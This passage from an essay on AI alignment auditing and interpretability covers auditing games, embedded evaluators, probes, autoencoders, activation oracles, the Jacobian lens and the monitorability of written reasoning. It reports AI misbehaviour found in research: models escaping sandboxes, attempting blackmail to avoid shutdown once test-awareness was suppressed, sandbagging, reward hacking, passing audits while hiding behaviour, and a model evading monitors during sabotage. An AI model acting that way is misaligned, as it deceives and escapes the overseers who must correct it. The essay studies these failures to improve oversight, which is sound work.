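They then gave the results to an agent running GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two versions of the model. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but saw no activations. The first agent correctly gave a more detailed description for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. With the activation differences but no prompts, the agent still identified the broad purpose 82% of the time.

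In the study by Minder and colleagues, access to internals more than doubled the success rate, while in AuditBench it hardly mattered. One difference is that they subtracted the original model, which cancelled out everything the two versions shared, and AuditBench's agent had no such tool. An outside auditor can use this method only if the developer also provides an earlier version of the model.

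The models were also unusually easy to interpret. Every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so a model could do slightly better in training by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the averaged difference from the activations. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

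Adding one unrelated document for every ten weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of relevant and unrelated documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. In AuditBench, the models trained on conversations saw equal amounts of relevant and ordinary examples, which may help explain why white-box tools helped so little there.

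In both studies, the auditors using the most successful methods were partly reconstructing the training data, from outputs in one study and from activations in the other. Having the model continue raw text works especially well on models trained on documents, presumably because they tend to produce similar documents. The invented Anthropic employees came from the training conversations, and the exaggerated cake model wrote about cakes. A developer can read that data directly, although a goal that emerged from trial and error during reinforcement learning might not appear in any document.

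### How realistic is a planted behaviour?

Nobody knows whether a behaviour that arose in ordinary training would be easier or harder to find than these. The traces that Minder and colleagues found suggest it would be harder, at least for methods that read activations. Minder and colleagues warn against assuming that a narrowly fine-tuned model resembles one with broader training, and Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about their own models.

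But people who plant behaviours also try to hide them, and behaviours that arise from ordinary training may not be hidden. Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't have to plan it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might have to work out when to do it in reasoning that an auditor could read, but it might also adapt to whatever the auditor tried.

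Planting a behavior in a model can also introduce faults by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their more secretive models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. This happened because about 11% of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they hadn't noticed, other researchers could have tested tools on a fault that nobody meant to plant.

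All of AuditBench's models have something to hide, and the agent knows it. The success rates therefore give no indication of how often the agent would accuse a sound model, which was the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit catches 58% of them but also accuses 20% of the sound ones. It would flag 29 bad models and 190 sound ones, so only about 13% of its accusations would be right. (The 20% is invented, since the benchmark doesn't measure it.)

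In most of these games, the models also weren't adapting to the method of inspection. Lamerton and Roger found that models can pass audits while keeping their hidden behaviour. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found the same, including for audits that used internals.

### What outside auditors may see

An outside auditor can use these methods only if the developer allows it. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same. Their access would be comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models.

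Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary, and such work has no uniform rules, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, so evaluators negotiate from a weak position.

That autumn, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could access, though it had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI were also arguing with evaluators about publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its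 discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Depending on the task, evaluators may get source code, training data, monitoring records and saved versions of models, and may talk to the researchers responsible.

Six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, may sample from saved versions of a model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read records of its behaviour. This sampling is still black-box access, though to versions the public never sees. Transluce will spend six weeks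 reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse model internals. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, but it will also publish some findings.

thezvi welcomes this access but calls it "nothing like employee level". The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

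Even so, the agreements cover some of what the audit studies found most useful. Apollo will have training data to search and saved versions of models from different points in training. If OpenAI lets it record their activations, it could subtract one version's activations from another's, as Minder and colleagues did, though the traces would probably be much fainter in a model with such varied training.

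## How far has interpretability justified assuming inspectable models?

OpenAI can give Goodfire every activation in a model, but Goodfire will learn only as much as its tools can extract from them. A researcher who states an alignment problem for a model with readable internals is betting on such tools. The bet is fair if four conditions hold:

1. The tools reach the part of the computation that matters, such as whatever makes the coding model leave out its security check.
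2. Their readings are faithful, meaning that they describe something the model uses. Researchers can test this by changing what a tool has found and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected.
3. The readings stay accurate when the training process, or the model's own goals, work against them.
4. The tools still work on the next architecture.

How strictly each condition must hold depends on the purpose. A tool that misses half of all hidden objectives is useful to a developer looking for leads, but not to one who wants to certify that a model has none.

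### How the tools work

The simplest tool is the probe, which gives each activation a weight fitted to examples with known answers, such as true and false statements. For activations *h*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the probe's estimate is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

With *w* = (3, −1) and *b* = −2, the activations (1.5, 0.5) give an estimate of 88%, and (0.5, 0.5) give 27%. This takes so little computation that a company can run a probe on every request. But a probe is only trained to make one distinction, and it will rely on any feature that separates the training examples. If the false statements happened to be shorter than the true ones, the probe may be detecting sentence length instead of truth.

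A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few features at a time. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* (never below zero), and λ sets the price of using features. Suppose three features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (2, 2) by giving the first two a strength of 2 each, or by giving the third a strength of about 2.83. The second way is cheaper, so training favours it.

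A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features, and a person names each feature from the texts that activate it. The features never reconstruct the activations perfectly, and a behaviour that depends on the missing part won't show up among them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on these features, and it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

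Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input, so that a developer can ask about them in plain language. The training tasks included answering questions about activations, classifying them, and predicting the text around them. In one test, the model being examined was playing a game in which it had to hint at the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the game's aim and the secret word. More varied training made the oracles better at answering questions unlike those they had trained on.

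The newest of the four tools comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. The older logit lens treats activations from a middle layer as if they were already in the form that the last layer uses. The Jacobian lens first measures how the two forms are related. For each layer ℓ, it averages the effect of a small change in the activations at position *t* on the final layer's activations at that position and every later one, *t′*:

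$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, so the lens picks up what an activation generally leads the model to say, regardless of its role in any one sentence. Suppose a small increase in one activation raises the score for "bank" at a rate of 3 per unit in one prompt, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The average rate is 2, so an activation of 0.5 adds 1 to the score (ignoring a final rescaling). The reading is the list of all the words ranked by score.

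Some of the readings are striking. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model output only the sentence, but the top words in the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as the researchers moved up through the layers.

### What the readings leave out

At any moment, a model makes meaningful use of about 25 of the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to words. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in its activations. Much of the remainder seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, so the coverage is probably less poor than it sounds.

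To find out which tasks depend on these directions, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest at each position, over a range of layers, and tested the model on fourteen kinds of task. It could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a passage. But the heaviest deletion reduced its accuracy to nearly zero on questions that required combining two facts. This is encouraging, since planning to deceive somebody presumably takes several linked steps too.

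A model can also use a fact that never appears in the readings. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to fit the past tense. When it only had to continue the passage, it got the tense right, but "past" was never among the top words in the readings. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised misbehaviour might be automatic in the same way, and they don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the directions they can read. If the coding model has left out the bank's security check in thousands of training examples, it may do so automatically, without the omission appearing in the readings.

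Planted faults were detectable with the lens, though. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the 2025 auditing game's model, which hides its aim of getting high scores from a flawed scoring system. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a version without the planted objective, or when the logit lens was used instead. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for an ordinary program to check credit card numbers, the top words in the lens output included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

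But the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, so they knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would see "reward" in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might well overlook it. The cheating model also showed no sign of trouble on prompts unrelated to code.

The lens also has more basic gaps. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In its standard form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and no single token means "leave out the check for this customer". Gurnee and colleagues have extended it to longer phrases, but the lens would still miss a concept that has no human name, which is the ontology mismatch problem from ELK.

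### Changing what the tools find

Faithfulness is easier to test than coverage because a researcher can change the activations behind a reading and see whether the model's output changes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was high in the reading. When they swapped the model's activations along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and changed nothing else, it answered "Rugby".

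They repeated this with fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, and the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then tried the same swap with more general representations, recorded when the model was about to discuss each item. They split each representation into a part that the lens can read and a part that it can't. The readable part held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part at the same strength worked in 5% of trials, and in none once they stopped the concept from returning to the readable directions.

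This is good evidence that the readings control what the model reports, but weaker evidence about what it does, because Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from effects on the model's words. They also tested behaviour, by training a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, although they hadn't trained it on that behaviour. Deleting the readable directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity" mostly undid the improvement.

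Activation oracles are harder to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from the text alone. If a developer asks an oracle whether the coding model knows about the hole in the bank's code, the oracle might reconstruct the code, spot the hole itself and answer "yes". The answer would seem to describe the coding model's knowledge but would actually come from the oracle's own analysis of the code. If the hole was too subtle for the oracle to spot, it would answer "no" even if the coding model knew about it. The paper proposes better training data and feeding the oracle activations from several layers at once, but leaves a lot of room for improvement.

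### Models that suspect a test

Developers especially want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Before release, the company tested the model on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox.

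| Model | Tasks in which it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which also reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The table therefore doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 learned to respect sandboxes or guessed more often that it was being tested. Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it expects the problem to grow.

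A developer with access to internals has a way to separate the two explanations, and Gurnee and colleagues tried it on an older model, Sonnet 4.5. The model played an assistant that reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readings of its internals included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

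In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then deleted about 30 directions for words like "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" and repeated the runs. This time the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

The ordinary tests therefore didn't show how the model might behave if it failed to recognise a test. If 180 independent runs produce no blackmail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.7%. That limit was sound for a model that recognised the test but far too low for the altered model, which chose blackmail in 7% of runs. The 7% isn't an estimate of what the model would do in a real company, because deleting "fake" and "fictional" may disturb other parts of its reasoning, and all the runs came from six versions of one story. In the other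 93% of runs, the altered model refused, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

Anthropic had already run a broader test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it also used activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect elsewhere. One explanation is that the model would be easier to misuse in real life than in tests. Another is that wondering whether it is being tested is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do so in real life too. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. He also noted that the suppression reduced the model's written awareness of being tested more than its unwritten awareness, so the intervention had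 only partly removed its target.

Such checks have since become routine at Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.7, the company searched transcripts from training for sparse autoencoder features linked to deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. It kept the transcripts on which a feature passed the 99th percentile, grouped them, and had people read them. This is a sensible way to find leads, but if the threshold comes from the same transcripts, it picks out the top 1% whether or not the model is deceptive, so the number of flagged transcripts doesn't show how common deception is.

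Three system cards from the following months show what else Anthropic has studied this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported internal evidence suggesting that the model recognised its reckless actions as transgressions, and that it didn't always write down its suspicion of being tested. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, as the company's August risk report had. That rating covers the whole model, and interpretability is only part of the basis for such judgements. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic also drew on outside tests, monitoring during training and reviews of transcripts from internal use.

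### What a model writes down

Reading a model's written reasoning takes only black-box access, but it gives a partial view of the model's internal reasoning, because a model sometimes needs to write to think. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the strongest readable directions, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at solving maths problems without writing out the steps than at solving the same problems step by step in writing. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to store internally. The longer the chain of steps in a task, the more of its reasoning a model may have to write where a monitor can read it.

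Models seem to be getting harder to inspect. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. The decline in monitorability held for most lengths of output, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the model's control over its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Such control also lets a model leave things out, though Forkast presents the rise as an improvement.

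OpenAI gives reasons not to overstate this. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to hide. The company found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also did better than Sol in tests of respect for security boundaries, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

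That last figure could mislead if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning. To take invented numbers, if each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. The separate tests of security boundaries make it unlikely that this explains the whole drop, but a developer can't conclude from fewer flags that behaviour has improved without knowing how well the monitor still works. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that don't rely only on its written reasoning.

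In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of its behaviour. But by November, Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when its overseers couldn't see its reasoning, according to the system card passage in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report. This implies that seeing the reasoning still helps overseers. Anthropic added that Mythos 5.2's absolute performance was low in the new tests of covert action.

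### Pressure and new designs

Readings of a model's internals can fail when developers train the model against them. Telling a model to hide a thought is a milder kind of pressure, and Sonnet 4.5 hid it badly. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to ignore a concept while copying text, the concept appeared in the readings less often than when they told it to concentrate on the concept, but more often than when they didn't mention it. This result is reassuring about models that are only following an instruction, but is weak evidence about a future model with a strong motive to hide something.

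Interpretability methods have carried over fairly well between models of the same general type. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results on smaller and larger Claude models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. A developer still has to fit new probes, train a new autoencoder and calculate a new lens for each model, although the lens needs only 1,000 prompts.

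All these models are transformers in which each layer runs once per token. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can do more thinking between one word and the next. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. They weren't necessarily claiming that the loops had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

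In principle, tools that read activations become more valuable as a model does more computation between words, because its text shows less of that computation. But researchers would have to show that the tools work on such models. In a looped model, the same layer may perform a different function on each pass, so a lens that averages over all the passes could hide those differences. Researchers could calculate a separate lens for each pass if the number of passes is small and fixed.

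### What researchers conclude

In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei set Anthropic the target of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Anthropic has since made checks of model internals a normal part of its testing, but detecting most problems is a demanding target. On AuditBench, agents with white-box tools found fewer than half of the planted behaviours, though those tools didn't include the Jacobian lens. If Anthropic reaches the target, researchers stating an alignment problem could reasonably assume a check that catches most flaws, but they would still have to specify what happens to the flaws it misses.

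In "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" (May 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that interpretability could detect deception reliably. He argued that the tools make too many errors, and that failing to find deception can't show there is none. He thought methods based on behaviour had serious limits too, so he recommended combining imperfect checks. Two checks that each miss 20% of deceptive models would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if both missed the same models. On Nanda's view, then, an alignment problem should give the developer several checks with known error rates, and solving it should include working out how far their errors overlap.

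His team went further in December 2025 with "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", which turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to concrete safety problems on which researchers can measure progress. It also recommended trying the simplest method first, which might be a probe or just prompting the model and reading its reasoning. A problem in this style would start from a decision, such as whether to release a model, and would use the model's internals only if they improved that decision. The blackmail experiment meets that standard, because reading Sonnet 4.5's answers would not have revealed the 13 attempts.

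FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has made a more hopeful case for white-box lie detectors, which classify a model's activations. The detectors would help reviewers who can't tell from an answer's text whether it is false. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 answers contain a hidden flaw, and that a detector flags 80% of the flawed answers and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 160 flawed answers and 490 sound ones, so the reviewers could study 650 answers closely instead of 10,000. This helps only if they can recognise the flaw when they look closely. An alignment problem based on this case would assume a detector of stated accuracy, and would have to specify whether that accuracy lasts once developers start to rely on it.

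The philosopher Joe Carlsmith combines the two kinds of evidence in "Giving AIs safe motivations" (2025). He wants a behavioural science of AI, built on many experiments on how models act in different conditions, and tools that make their thinking more transparent. In Carlsmith's terms, the problem would be to determine how far results from safe experiments carry over to situations where misbehaviour would be disastrous. The developer could use the model's internals to test a particular rival explanation of good behaviour, such as "the model knew it was a test", without assuming that anyone can read the rest of the model.
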